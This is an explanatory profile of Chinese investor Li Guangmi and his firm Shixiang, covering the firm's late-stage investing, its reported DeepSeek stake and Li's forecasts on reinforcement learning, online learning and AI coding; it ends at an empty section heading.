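# Li Guangmi: investor, founder of Shixiang and commentator on frontier AI

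## Who is Li Guangmi, and how does Shixiang invest?

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor and a commentator on artificial intelligence. Li worked at Sequoia China, one of the country's best-known venture capital firms, and founded Shixiang (拾象) in late 2019. Shixiang, which also uses the names Shixiang Tech and Shixiang Capital, is a Beijing firm that researches technology companies and buys shares in them. It favours very large companies that have not yet listed on a stock exchange. The firm also runs a public research channel, Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽).

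Li's investing and commentary both centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on which one is used. The companies closest to building AGI are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, the Chinese company in which Shixiang reportedly made its largest known investment.

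Senior figures in Chinese AI take Li's questions in public. On January 10, 2026, Li moderated the panel at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing held by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged translation of the event, the panellists included Zhipu founder Tang Jie and Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, joined remotely. Stellar Moments' *Can China's AI Lead the World in the Next Five Years?* (2026) identifies the moderator as chief executive of Shixiang. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* noted that people from these rival companies rarely sat at one table.

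Li asked several questions that an investor would ask. Li pressed Yao to name the company most likely to lead the next big change in how AI is built, and Yao chose OpenAI. Li also asked Lin whether general-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were an opening for start-ups or whether the model companies would end up building them. Lin replied that working on foundation models was no reason to act as a start-up mentor, ChinaTalk reported. Li's role as moderator is good evidence of standing and access, but it doesn't show whether Li's forecasts are good.

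### From Sequoia China to Shixiang

The fullest account of Li's career is F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, an entry in a directory that helps founders find investors. F4 Fund credits the entry to an in-house "Research Engine" and last updated it on September 4, 2026. Shixiang has not claimed the entry, so the firm has probably not checked it. Most of the biographical and financial details below come only from this entry.

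According to F4 Fund, Li graduated in 2015, joined Sequoia China's technology, media and telecommunications (TMT) team, and left after about four years to start Shixiang. Altss' *Shixiang*, an entry in another investor directory, gives the founding year as 2019, which fits this timeline. F4 Fund doesn't name Li's university, field of study or any specific deals from the Sequoia years, and neither directory explains why Li left.

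Shixiang may well have begun as a general technology investor and moved towards AI as the field grew. It was founded in late 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three of the four holdings that F4 Fund names are not primarily AI companies. Li has also kept ties with former employer Sequoia China, which now operates as HongShan. In June 2025 Li gave a talk on AGI and language models at HongShan's AI Day, according to F4 Fund.

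### Whose money Shixiang manages, and what it buys

In an investment fund, a manager usually chooses the investments and limited partners supply most of the money. The limited partners have little or no say in what the manager buys, and can lose no more than they put in. F4 Fund reports that Shixiang's limited partners are Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs from what Chinese business writers call the new economy, and that they invest through Shixiang to get a share in technology companies around the world. So the firm largely invests Chinese money in companies that are often American. It has offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, and some presence in Silicon Valley.

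Shixiang is small for this work, with between 11 and 50 staff according to both F4 Fund and ZoomInfo's *Shixiang Tech*, a business directory entry. ZoomInfo lists a vice president for "Investment & Research", which suggests that the same people write the research and choose the shares. Shixiang calls its model "research first", according to F4 Fund, and starts from the belief that the growth of AI capability matters more than anything else in this technology cycle. Four themes follow from that belief: AGI labs, robotics, AI for scientific discovery, and software designed for AI agents. Zhong Kaiqi leads the AI research. Shixiang does not disclose how it makes decisions. F4 Fund suggests that Li or a small group of partners decides, but this is a guess based on the firm's size.

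Most venture capital firms make their name by backing young companies. They buy a large share of a start-up for a small sum, expect most of their choices to fail, and rely on a few enormous successes. Shixiang mostly buys at the other end. F4 Fund describes its positions as growth-stage or late-stage, and says that it usually joins rounds that other investors lead. (Altss lists start-ups among its targets as well, without naming any.)

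Late investing suits Shixiang's backers, such as internet entrepreneurs who want a share in the world's leading, established technology companies. It also fits the belief that training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can compete, and that those companies become large early. A small research team can follow a few dozen such companies closely, but it would struggle to do so for hundreds of start-ups, each of which may want help with hiring and finding customers.

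Investing late limits the possible return. A stake bought when a company is worth $10 million grows a hundredfold if the company reaches $1 billion, as some start-ups in every generation do. For a stake bought at $50 billion to grow as much, the company would have to reach $5 trillion. Late investors accept smaller multiples in return for a smaller chance of losing everything, and their returns depend heavily on the price they pay.

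An investor can buy into a private company in two ways. In a primary purchase, the company issues new shares and keeps the money. In a secondary purchase, the investor buys existing shares, typically from an early employee or an older fund that wants cash, and the company receives nothing. The buyer and seller agree the price, so it can be above or below the price of the company's last funding round. The company can often block the sale or buy the shares itself. Secondary purchases matter to a firm like Shixiang because some of the most sought-after private companies seldom sell new shares to outsiders.

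F4 Fund reports that Shixiang buys both new and second-hand private shares. It quotes the Chinese phrase 一二级联动, which it translates as "primary-and-secondary". In Chinese finance, the phrase normally refers to the private market and the stock market working together, so Shixiang may instead mean that it invests in companies both before and after they list.

The same doubt applies to the firm's main fund, which F4 Fund describes as a "long-only" fund of roughly $500 million. A long-only fund makes money only when its holdings rise in value. It does not sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Investors mostly use the label for funds that hold listed shares, since it is very hard to short a private company. Shixiang's fund may well hold some listed companies, but F4 Fund gives no breakdown.

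### How large the firm is

According to F4 Fund, public reporting credits Shixiang with investing more than $1 billion in over 20 private technology companies, which together are worth more than $600 billion. The $600 billion is the value of the whole companies, including shares owned by others. If Shixiang owned a ten-thousandth of a company worth $300 billion, that company would add $300 billion to the total, but Shixiang's shares would be worth $30 million. The $1 billion is a much better guide to the firm's size. It is less than 0.2% of $600 billion, although the comparison is rough because one figure is money spent and the other is present value.

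The $600 billion total also looks out of date, because it includes SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. By June 16, 2026, SpaceX was publicly traded, and that day it was briefly worth more than Microsoft, according to the news ticker beside TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). Microsoft has been worth more than $600 billion for years, so SpaceX alone would now exceed the reported total.

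F4 Fund lists $1.5 billion of assets under management, while Altss lists the amount as undisclosed. F4 Fund also gives a range of $10 million to $250 million for a single investment, but its entry states that Shixiang does not publish such figures, so both numbers are best read as estimates.

F4 Fund names four holdings:

- ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok
- SpaceX
- Epic Games, the American maker of the game *Fortnite*
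- DeepSeek

It gives no purchase price or number of shares for the first three, so nobody outside the firm can work out how well Shixiang has done. Two of the four, ByteDance and DeepSeek, compete directly. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has overtaken DeepSeek as the most-used AI app in China, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, does not belong on the list. Li has publicly discussed it as part of a "global AGI portfolio", an example of how an investor might divide money among AI companies. F4 Fund treats this as commentary and leaves Anthropic out of Shixiang's holdings. More than a dozen of Shixiang's reported investments remain unnamed, so it could have a stake in a company that is not on the list.

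### The DeepSeek investment

DeepSeek is the only holding with enough numbers available to show how such an investment works. Liang Wenfeng, who made a fortune running the hedge fund High-Flyer Quant, founded the lab in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. DeepSeek took no outside money for three years. It opened talks with investors in April 2026 at a valuation of around $10 billion, which had passed $50 billion by the time the round closed in June.

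Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had to disclose that it had invested in DeepSeek indirectly through a private equity fund. Its July filing showed that DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a post-money valuation, which includes the new money, of more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, citing one unnamed source. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* cited Reuters for a range of $52 billion to $59 billion. The lower figure is safer because a company's regulatory filing is stronger evidence than an anonymous source.

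Shixiang invested 1.5 billion yuan (about $220 million at the exchange rate Caixin used), according to F4 Fund, which takes the number from the Chinese news site Sina Finance. TMTPost and Sacra both name the main outside investors without mentioning Shixiang, but their lists are incomplete. Sacra counts 12 institutional investors and names only some of them, so a firm of Shixiang's size could be among the rest. The investment is plausible, but the claim is based on F4 Fund's entry and still needs confirmation from a filing or one of the parties.

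If the figure is right, the shares work out as follows:

$$\frac{1.5}{50} = 3\% \text{ of the round}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{350} \approx 0.43\% \text{ of the company}$$

The stake would be just under 0.38% at Jiang and Chen's higher valuation. Liang personally supplied about 20 billion yuan of the round, so Shixiang's share of the outside money was closer to 5%. Tencent, the largest outside investor, contributed about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to Sacra.

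The sum was very large for Shixiang, equal to more than two-fifths of the $500 million fund. Few managers would put that much of one fund into one company, so the money may have come at least partly from elsewhere. Altss reports that Shixiang also invests through special purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist to hold a single investment. Such a vehicle would let Shixiang's clients choose to join this one deal.

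The terms were unusually hard on investors. Most had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages and that holds the stake in DeepSeek. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. In return they receive financial information on preferential terms and a priority right to take part in later rounds, TMTPost reported. The one exception was a state-backed fund for the AI industry, which invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, has voting rights and is not subject to the five-year lock-up. The Decoder and TMTPost both drew on the American news site The Information, so they do not independently confirm each other. When TMTPost published its report in June, neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed the terms.

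If Shixiang invested on the same terms as most others, a client's money went to a Shixiang fund or vehicle, then to Liang's partnership, and then to DeepSeek. Liang's team required proof of identity for the limited partners behind every fund in the round, according to a person familiar with the deal whom TMTPost cited.

Shixiang presents itself as an investor that bets on a decade, so a five-year lock-up is a smaller concession for it than for a trader. Giving up its vote is a bigger one. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would work only on whatever makes its models more intelligent, a source told Jiang and Chen. If Shixiang comes to disagree with putting research ahead of profit before the middle of 2031, it can neither vote against Liang nor sell.

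The price also left little room for disappointment. By Sacra's figures, DeepSeek's annualized revenue was $450 million in July, so the June valuation was about 115 times revenue. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $1 billion in September.

A second, larger round may already have increased the value of the stake. Sacra, citing the funding database Crunchbase, reports that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October 2026 at a $90 billion valuation. The evidence for this round is much weaker than for the June round. No filing supports it, and the top of Sacra's profile of DeepSeek still lists the valuation as $51.82 billion.

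If the October figures are correct, the $90 billion includes the new money, and Shixiang bought no more shares, the new shares would leave the earlier owners with about 82% of the company and reduce Shixiang's stake from 0.43% to about 0.35%. That stake would be worth about $317 million, a gain of about 43% in four months. Shixiang could not sell any of it until the lock-up ends.

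## How did Li become a prominent commentator on AI?

Li's public profile grew out of the research Shixiang does to decide which shares to buy. Most investment firms keep such research private, but Shixiang publishes some of it through Overseas Unicorn. Li then spent hours at a time on a recurring podcast explaining the AI industry to a general business audience. By January 2026, Li was questioning the heads of rival Chinese AI teams on stage.

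### Overseas Unicorn

A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion, so the channel's name describes the kind of company Shixiang likes to buy. F4 Fund credits the channel with nearly 200 research reports and a companion podcast, but doesn't say when it started or when it shifted from overseas software companies to AI. It had made that shift by February 2024, when its interviewers asked a Chinese founder detailed questions about how to train language models. Even if the channel is as old as Shixiang, 200 reports would mean one about every two weeks, a demanding pace for such a small firm.

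Li produces this work with a research team at Shixiang. Zhong Kaiqi, who leads the firm's AI research, co-writes its work on AGI and presents it with Li, including on podcasts. Other staff conduct and edit interviews. Li is the team's best-known member, and some of the judgements the public associates with Li probably began with colleagues.

Besides interviews, the team publishes regular surveys of the AI industry. One from August 2025 covered how the labs' technical plans were diverging and what besides technology might protect an AI product from competitors. It also included Li's "global AGI portfolio". A more recent one is titled "The New AGI Landscape 2026 Q1".

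Shixiang sums up the link between research and investment in the slogan "Research the curve. Bet the decade." The curve is the improvement of AI over time. The team tries to judge which ability will become useful next, then works out which kinds of company would benefit. In robotics, for example, Shixiang expects a breakthrough from models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movement, so it looks at robot makers, suppliers of simulations and training data, and developers of the models.

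Outsiders cannot easily check how closely the firm follows this method. F4 Fund does not connect any particular report to a purchase, and DeepSeek is the only one of Shixiang's four named holdings that clearly fits its AI themes. Shixiang is a small investor that rarely leads funding rounds, so it has to persuade founders and shareholders to deal with it. Publishing may help simply because a well-informed interview is a good introduction.

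### The interview with Yang Zhilin

On February 21, 2024, Overseas Unicorn published a long interview with Yang Zhilin, a founder of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, which makes the chatbot Kimi. The headline was a question about how a new AGI company could surpass OpenAI. Moonshot was less than two years old. Yang had worked at Google Brain and Meta AI and was first author on two widely cited papers on language models.

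ChinaTalk's English translation of the interview, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, lists the interviewers as Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi. It labels every question "Overseas Unicorn", so readers cannot tell which ones Li asked.

The interviewers began by asking whether a start-up with limited computing power could still train a leading model. Yang replied that computing power was necessary. He said the scaling law was the only thing that had really worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. According to this law, a model's error falls predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Training the best models of the time took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations. Yang was confident that within a year Moonshot could train a model using 10²⁶.

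That was an ambitious target. The interviewers estimated that OpenAI had at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its next model, with up to 30,000 working together in one cluster. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a cluster of 30,000 would take about three months:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{30{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 96 \text{ days}$$

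A start-up with a tenth of the chips would need more than two and a half years. The interviewers moved on to how Moonshot's path would differ from OpenAI's without asking how the company would get enough chips.

Yang conceded that OpenAI was ahead at the basic task of training ever larger models to predict the next piece of text, because it had invested in it for four or five years. But he saw two large unsolved problems. One was how to represent everything, from a book to a three-dimensional scene, in a form a single model could handle. The other was how to keep improving models once human-made data ran short. Different solutions would lead to different products, which left room for a newcomer.

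Moonshot bet on long context, the ability of a model to take in a lot of material at once. A user could give Kimi 50 résumés and ask it to pick suitable candidates. When the interviewers pointed out that OpenAI now had some of this ability, Yang answered that ChatGPT still treated every user much the same. With a long enough context, a model could draw on a person's whole history of conversations and adapt to them without retraining. Yang also wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's commercial sense.

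Some of the questions show how closely the team followed technical debates. The interviewers said that some people did not count "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, as true scaling. Yang replied that such models follow a different scaling law, because a developer can add parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, without adding calculations. The interviewers also asked whether energy would be the bottleneck in 2025. Yang predicted that by 2026 models might use ten times as much computing power for running as for training, much of it to produce their own training data. That work could be spread over many sites, which would ease the demand for power in any one place.

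The translation brought Yang's ideas to the English-speaking readers of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, but it did less to raise Li's profile. ChinaTalk's introduction describes Yang's career at length and names Overseas Unicorn as the publisher. Li appears only as "Guangmi" in the list of interviewers.

### The Global Large Model Quarterly

Li is more visible in the Global Large Model Quarterly (全球大模型季报), a series of conversations on Zhang Xiaojun's business podcast. Zhang is a financial journalist who covers Chinese technology companies and won Asian journalism awards every year from 2022 to 2024. The podcast began on April 29, 2022 and had reached 161 episodes by October 21, 2026, according to *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, a Pod Engine directory entry that includes the show's own description. Episodes last two to seven hours.

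In the quarterly editions, Li discusses what the frontier labs have done and where they are heading. The fourth edition came out in September 2024 and the ninth on April 14, 2026, so new editions have appeared about every four months rather than every three. At that pace, the first edition would have come out in autumn 2023, though this is only an estimate.

It is unclear whether a tenth edition has appeared. The three latest episodes that Pod Engine lists, from September 3 to October 21, 2026, all feature other guests. One of them, Zeng Ming, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not be the big winners of the AI era, according to the episode's title, so regular listeners also hear views that conflict with the case for betting on the leading labs.

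Conversations this long are not unusual in Chinese podcasting. Li Mengying (李梦颖, 2025) found in *对话的力量*, a Fudan University report on the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou, that specialist talks on technology and business commonly last two or three hours. The average episode on the app runs for 59 minutes, and about 61% of users finish an episode. Knowledge workers make up 45% of users and students 29%. They are a natural audience for a detailed account of the AI industry, although the report gives no figures for Zhang's show.

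There is no reliable figure for how many people listen to Li. Pod Engine lists 50 ratings of the show, 33 on Spotify and 17 on the American version of Apple Podcasts. Only some listeners leave ratings, and neither count covers Xiaoyuzhou, so these numbers are almost no help in estimating the show's audience in China.

### Questioning China's AI leaders

Li also speaks at industry events. According to F4 Fund, Li's talk at HongShan's AI Day in June 2025 included predictions for that year. HongShan is Li's former employer, so the invitation is not surprising. The AGI-Next panel in January 2026 was harder and is a better sign of Li's standing, because Li had to get useful answers from people who compete with one another.

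Two of the four panellists had interests at stake. Tang Jie had convened the summit and just taken Zhipu public, and Lin Junyang's Qwen models competed with Zhipu's. The panel was Yao Shunyu's first public appearance since joining Tencent. The fourth panellist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is known for federated learning, a way for organisations to train a model together without pooling their private data. Yang Zhilin gave a talk that day about Moonshot's newest models but did not join the panel.

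Li took the group through four topics:

- whether AI companies were starting to specialise
- what the next major method of building AI would be
- what agents would be able to do in 2026
- whether a Chinese company could lead the world

Both English versions of the discussion are edited. ChinaTalk cut the day's 40-page Chinese transcript by half, and Geopolitechs includes several exchanges that ChinaTalk left out. The two versions often differ in wording, so the substance of an answer is more reliable than its exact wording.

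Li asked Yao what third method, or "paradigm", might follow pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it tries things and adjusts based on a score for the result. Li mentioned a common view that pretraining had already delivered 70% to 80% of its possible gains.

Yao argued that self-learning, in which an AI system keeps improving from its own experience, had already begun. The coding company Cursor was retraining its models on fresh user data every few hours. Yao said that Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code of its own project. Yao thought the main obstacle was a lack of imagination, in that people had not decided what a self-learning system would have to do to convince them. It might need to make money by trading, or solve a scientific problem that humans had failed to solve.

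Yao picked OpenAI to lead any new paradigm that emerged in 2027, but thought commercial pressures had weakened its ability to innovate. The other panellists did not agree on the timing. Tang was certain that a new paradigm would arrive in 2026, because adding data and computing power alone was becoming a very expensive way to improve a model. Lin thought that reinforcement learning was still at an early stage and that developers had not yet given it nearly enough computing power.

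Li pressed Lin hardest on the prospects for start-ups. Lin declined to act as a mentor, but said that a small company could succeed with a general-purpose agent if it built a better product around a model than the model's own maker could. Lin also said that the most valuable problems were rare ones that people could find no help with elsewhere. Li objected that the model companies already had the computing power and data to solve those too. Lin agreed, saying that reinforcement learning had made it much easier to correct a model's weaknesses, even without carefully labelled examples. The answer was discouraging for investors in small agent companies, but it suited Li's firm, which prefers large labs.

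On the last topic, which produced the panel's most quoted number, Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the chance was quite high, provided that China could make advanced chips and find more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Lin called it a dangerous question and talked at length about the obstacles without giving a figure. Lin said American companies had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power and spent much of it on research, while Alibaba's team used most of its own to meet existing commitments.

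When Li asked for a number, Lin answered 20% and considered that optimistic. Li then asked whether the widening gap in computing power was frightening. Lin replied that people in the field could not let themselves be afraid, and that being useful mattered more than being first in the world.

These answers are the panellists' opinions, and Li's questions are weak evidence of Li's own beliefs, because a moderator may repeat a popular view simply to start an argument. Li did give personal views twice. After Tang predicted a new paradigm in 2026, Li was also very optimistic, reasoning that each leading lab's computing power grew about tenfold a year and that more experiments made a breakthrough more likely. At the end, Li appealed for more money and computing power for China's AGI industry, so that young researchers could work for three to five years and perhaps become the country's equivalents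 of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

Li had a financial interest in making that appeal, since Shixiang makes money when technology companies rise in value. Five months later, it reportedly invested in DeepSeek. The panellists also had good reason to be courteous to Li, because he invests in AI labs.

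## What has Li argued about AI, and how has it held up?

Li makes most public forecasts aloud, in the Global Large Model Quarterly, and seldom gives dates or numbers. This report takes Li's arguments in the fourth, fifth and ninth editions from machine-made summaries. For the eighth, it uses a machine transcript that is scrambled in many places, though some long Chinese passages are intact. The general direction of each argument is therefore more reliable than the exact wording.

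### The turn to reinforcement learning

In the fourth edition, about a week before OpenAI released its o1 model on September 12, 2024, Li argued that labs might be getting less out of pretraining alone. Li said they were turning to self-play reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, a model reads part of a text and guesses what comes next. A program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the right continuation becomes more likely. Repeated over trillions of words, this teaches the model grammar, facts and some reasoning. The scaling law describes how its error $L$ falls as computing power $C$ grows:

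$$L(C) \approx L_0 + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $L_0$ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and researchers measure $a$ and $b$ by experiment. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much computing cuts the removable error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. The law therefore predicts that further gains will require more and more computing, so a slowdown doesn't mean that the law has failed.

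Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the hard part is finding a trustworthy score. Self-play gets one from the rules of a game. The model plays against a copy of itself, training favours the winner's moves, and the improved model becomes the next opponent, so the opponent improves at the same pace as the player. Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* describes how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, began with random moves and came to play much better than the original AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaZero, also played chess and the Japanese game shogi.

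Li had the direction right. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. At first, some people saw o1 as the biggest leap since GPT-4 and others thought the excitement was overdone, according to Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*. The doubts soon faded, and Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, credited reinforcement learning with the rapid progress of reasoning models, including their higher scores on real software engineering tasks.

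"Self-play" was a poorer description of what the labs did. After leaving Alibaba in March 2026, Lin Junyang published an essay on how AI training had changed. By TMTPost's account, Lin wrote that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 depended on reinforcement learning in fields such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. That requires no opponent. DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025. The model writes several answers to one problem, a checker gives each a score $r_i$, and training compares each score with the rest of the group:

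$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two answers out of eight are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the normalized score is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. Once the model solves every problem, the scores no longer differ and it learns nothing more until somebody supplies harder problems. In self-play, the stronger opponent provides the added difficulty automatically.

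OpenAI has not described o1's training in the same detail, so outsiders can't rule out that it included some self-play. Some Chinese analysts also used "self-play" loosely, for any model that learns from its own attempts, and Li's forecast was accurate in that sense.

The episode's title mentions o1, which OpenAI had not yet announced when the episode came out. Someone probably edited the title later, so it isn't evidence that Li foresaw the release in detail. Li deserves credit for telling a general audience about the change before it became obvious, but the idea was already circulating. Press reports had described an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry since July 2024.

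Views differed on whether pretraining had stalled. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka took the muted response to GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, neither of which was specially trained in reasoning, as a sign that size and data alone were nearing their limits. Zhipu's chief executive was less gloomy in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, saying that fears of running out of data had eased as researchers found ways to deal with the problem, and that the worry had moved to computing power. In December 2025 Li thought that pretraining had delivered most of its gains but still had some room. This fits his 2024 view, which suggested only a slowdown, not a stall.

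Reinforcement learning has limits of its own. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes smooth and predictable gains from larger training runs, though "scaling law" has a different meaning there than in pretraining. The gains can require a lot of computing. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare training a reasoning model more with letting it compute for longer on each answer. A gain that took 100 times as much computing at the answering stage typically took 10,000 times as much in training. Labs could manage such increases at first because they started from very little. Raschka reports that OpenAI staff said o3 used ten times the training computing of o1. Ord expects further jumps of that kind to become impractical soon.

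### The contest to be the next Google

In the fifth edition, Li predicted that chat products in both the United States and China would end up competing to be the next Google. People who ask a chatbot for a restaurant or a diagnosis no longer need a page of links, so the most popular chatbot could replace search as the place where people start. The fifth edition probably dates from around the end of 2024, because Zhang introduced the eighth as their third year-end conversation.

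In the United States, the contest took roughly that shape, except that Google was one of the strongest competitors. By December 2025, Li saw OpenAI as the only company with a chance of displacing it. Google's Gemini models had caught up on technical tests, but Li cared more about how many people returned every day, and ChatGPT was still far ahead on that measure. In China, companies were never competing to replace Google search, which is not available on the mainland. Doubao's lead over DeepSeek suggests that the consumer product experience of its owner, ByteDance, mattered at least as much as having a famous model.

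The labs did not converge. F4 Fund notes that their diverging technical plans were a main theme of Shixiang's own August 2025 survey. Anthropic concentrated on coding and business customers, and DeepSeek put research ahead of products. Li's forecast described the market for general chatbots well, but that market was only part of the industry.

### The "AI war"

Zhang opened the eighth edition, on December 24, 2025, by remarking that realism about AGI had returned. Many investors were asking whether AI was a bubble. Li answered that it was a war no large company could risk losing, so all of them would keep spending, and many would never get their money back.

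A war and a bubble can happen at the same time. In a bubble, prices rise above what future income can justify. By Li's argument, a sensible company might knowingly overspend because falling behind looks worse than wasting money. If anything, that makes a bubble more likely, because each company has to match its rivals' spending whatever the expected return.

According to Li, Meta planned to invest about $120 billion in 2026 but had roughly $50 billion in cash. (The machine summary of the episode wrongly gives the investment as $1.2 trillion.) Li argued that another leading model would only meet the minimum expected of Meta, and that it needed a hit on the scale of ChatGPT to justify the spending.

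Li also estimated what OpenAI might earn from subscriptions in 2030. If 10% of its users paid, it would have 400 million subscribers, about as many as Microsoft Office by Li's reckoning. At $200 a year each, the total would be:

$$400 \text{ million} \times \$200 = \$80 \text{ billion a year}$$

The estimate is based on about four billion users, roughly half of humanity. Even so, OpenAI's computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion equalled more than 17 years of that income. Li did not expect OpenAI to run short of cash within two or three years. Zhang pointed out that the rest of the money would have to come from work that people are now paid to do. Li replied that this depended on how capable AI became and whether it was cheaper than a person, which was largely a matter of electricity prices.

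Li remained highly confident that existing methods could make models smarter than the great majority of office workers. Li's new caution was mostly about money and timing. Although Li's firm lists robotics among its four themes, Li seems to have been more cautious about robots, placing them somewhere between "GPT-0.5" and GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

Investors were still paying high prices in 2026, as DeepSeek's June funding round showed. Those prices could support either Li's claim of a war or a sceptic's claim of a bubble.

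Li also expected the industry to form two alliances, one around Google and one around OpenAI, because other companies would combine against whichever of them pulled ahead. Anthropic doesn't fit this prediction well because it competes with both. The machine-generated summary of the episode lists Anthropic as a secondary player, but in late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

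### Online learning

The same episode named online learning, which researchers also call continual learning, as the next paradigm after pretraining and reinforcement learning. An ordinary model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. A product can place earlier conversations in the model's context, but a user's correction doesn't change the model itself. With online learning it would, and the model would keep improving as people used it.

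Li compared the shift to online learning with the move from desktop computers to phones. In Li's view, the mobile internet became ten times larger because phones absorbed people's preferences through daily use, and a model that learned online would absorb their intelligence as well. Li likened pretraining to oil and online learning to nuclear fusion, which would be enormous if it worked. Online learning would first need better foundations, including longer contexts and LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This might make it affordable to adapt a model to one person or company.

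Labs had good reasons for not simply switching this on. A model that learns something new can lose older skills. Users are also unreliable teachers because, unlike a maths checker, they may reward flattery or deliberately feed a model false information.

Li hoped to see the new paradigm in 2026. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu cited Cursor's frequent retraining as a sign that self-learning had begun. That retraining looks more like reinforcement learning on a very short cycle, in which the company gathers users' reactions, retrains the model, and gives everyone the new version. Li had described something stronger, a model that learns faster from much less data. But he set no test for its arrival, so people can disagree about whether Cursor counts.

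In a March 2026 essay, Lin backed a different successor, "agentic thinking", in which a model reasons in order to act, choosing tools, dealing with unexpected results and revising its plan after a failure. Training would then centre on the model together with the environment it acts in, TMTPost reports, and the advantage would go to whoever built the best environments. Agentic thinking overlaps with online learning, since an agent at work produces plenty of feedback. But a lab can train an agent in simulated workplaces before any customer uses it, so progress on agents does not necessarily mean that online learning has been achieved.

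### Coding and the new operating system

In the ninth edition, on April 14, 2026, Li called coding the second act of AGI and argued that Anthropic had gained by betting on it. Li added that models were becoming a new kind of operating system.

The argument about coding grew out of the earlier ones. In December, Li had compared ChatGPT and coding tools to Amazon's early business in books, which gave Amazon the warehouses, deliveries and customers it then used to sell everything else. A model company could likewise start with code and add data for spreadsheets, slides or finance. Code also suits reinforcement learning very well, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Li's 2024 forecast helps to explain why coding advanced so quickly.

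Events have supported Li's claim about coding. By late 2026, AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the leading labs. Li's point about Anthropic is also plausible, but Li made it after the company's success was already visible. Four months earlier, Li had focused mainly on the competition between OpenAI and Google. A breakdown of Anthropic's revenue by product would test the point better than its total revenue, which also includes chat subscriptions and sales to companies that use Claude for other work.

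Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research had already compared large models to operating systems, such as Windows and Linux on computers and iOS and Android on phones. Part of the comparison works well, because other companies build products on top of a model and its maker can copy the best of them. Lin acknowledged this danger to start-ups when Li raised it in January.

The comparison is weaker on what made Windows so profitable. People stayed with Windows because their programs ran on it, and programmers wrote for Windows because the users were there. An extra user does much less to make a chatbot valuable to everyone else, and a developer can often replace one company's model with another's. Li's own remark in December that the labs kept overtaking one another also suggests that customers can leave easily, since a rival's lead would matter much less if they couldn't. Memory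 of a user's past work or online learning could make leaving harder and give the labs the position that "operating system" implies.

### China, chips and safety

Li's comments on the race between the United States and China are mostly advocacy. At the start of the December episode, a speaker says that a major purpose of the podcast is to spur Chinese technology companies to buy more chips, so that young researchers get more chances to use them. The transcript does not identify the speaker, but the statement matches the appeal Li made at AGI-Next a few weeks later.

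More money for chips can't solve the whole problem, because American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Li did not give the AGI-Next panel personal odds on a Chinese company leading the world.

Little is on record about Li's views on AI safety or regulation.

### The model portfolio and the question of interest

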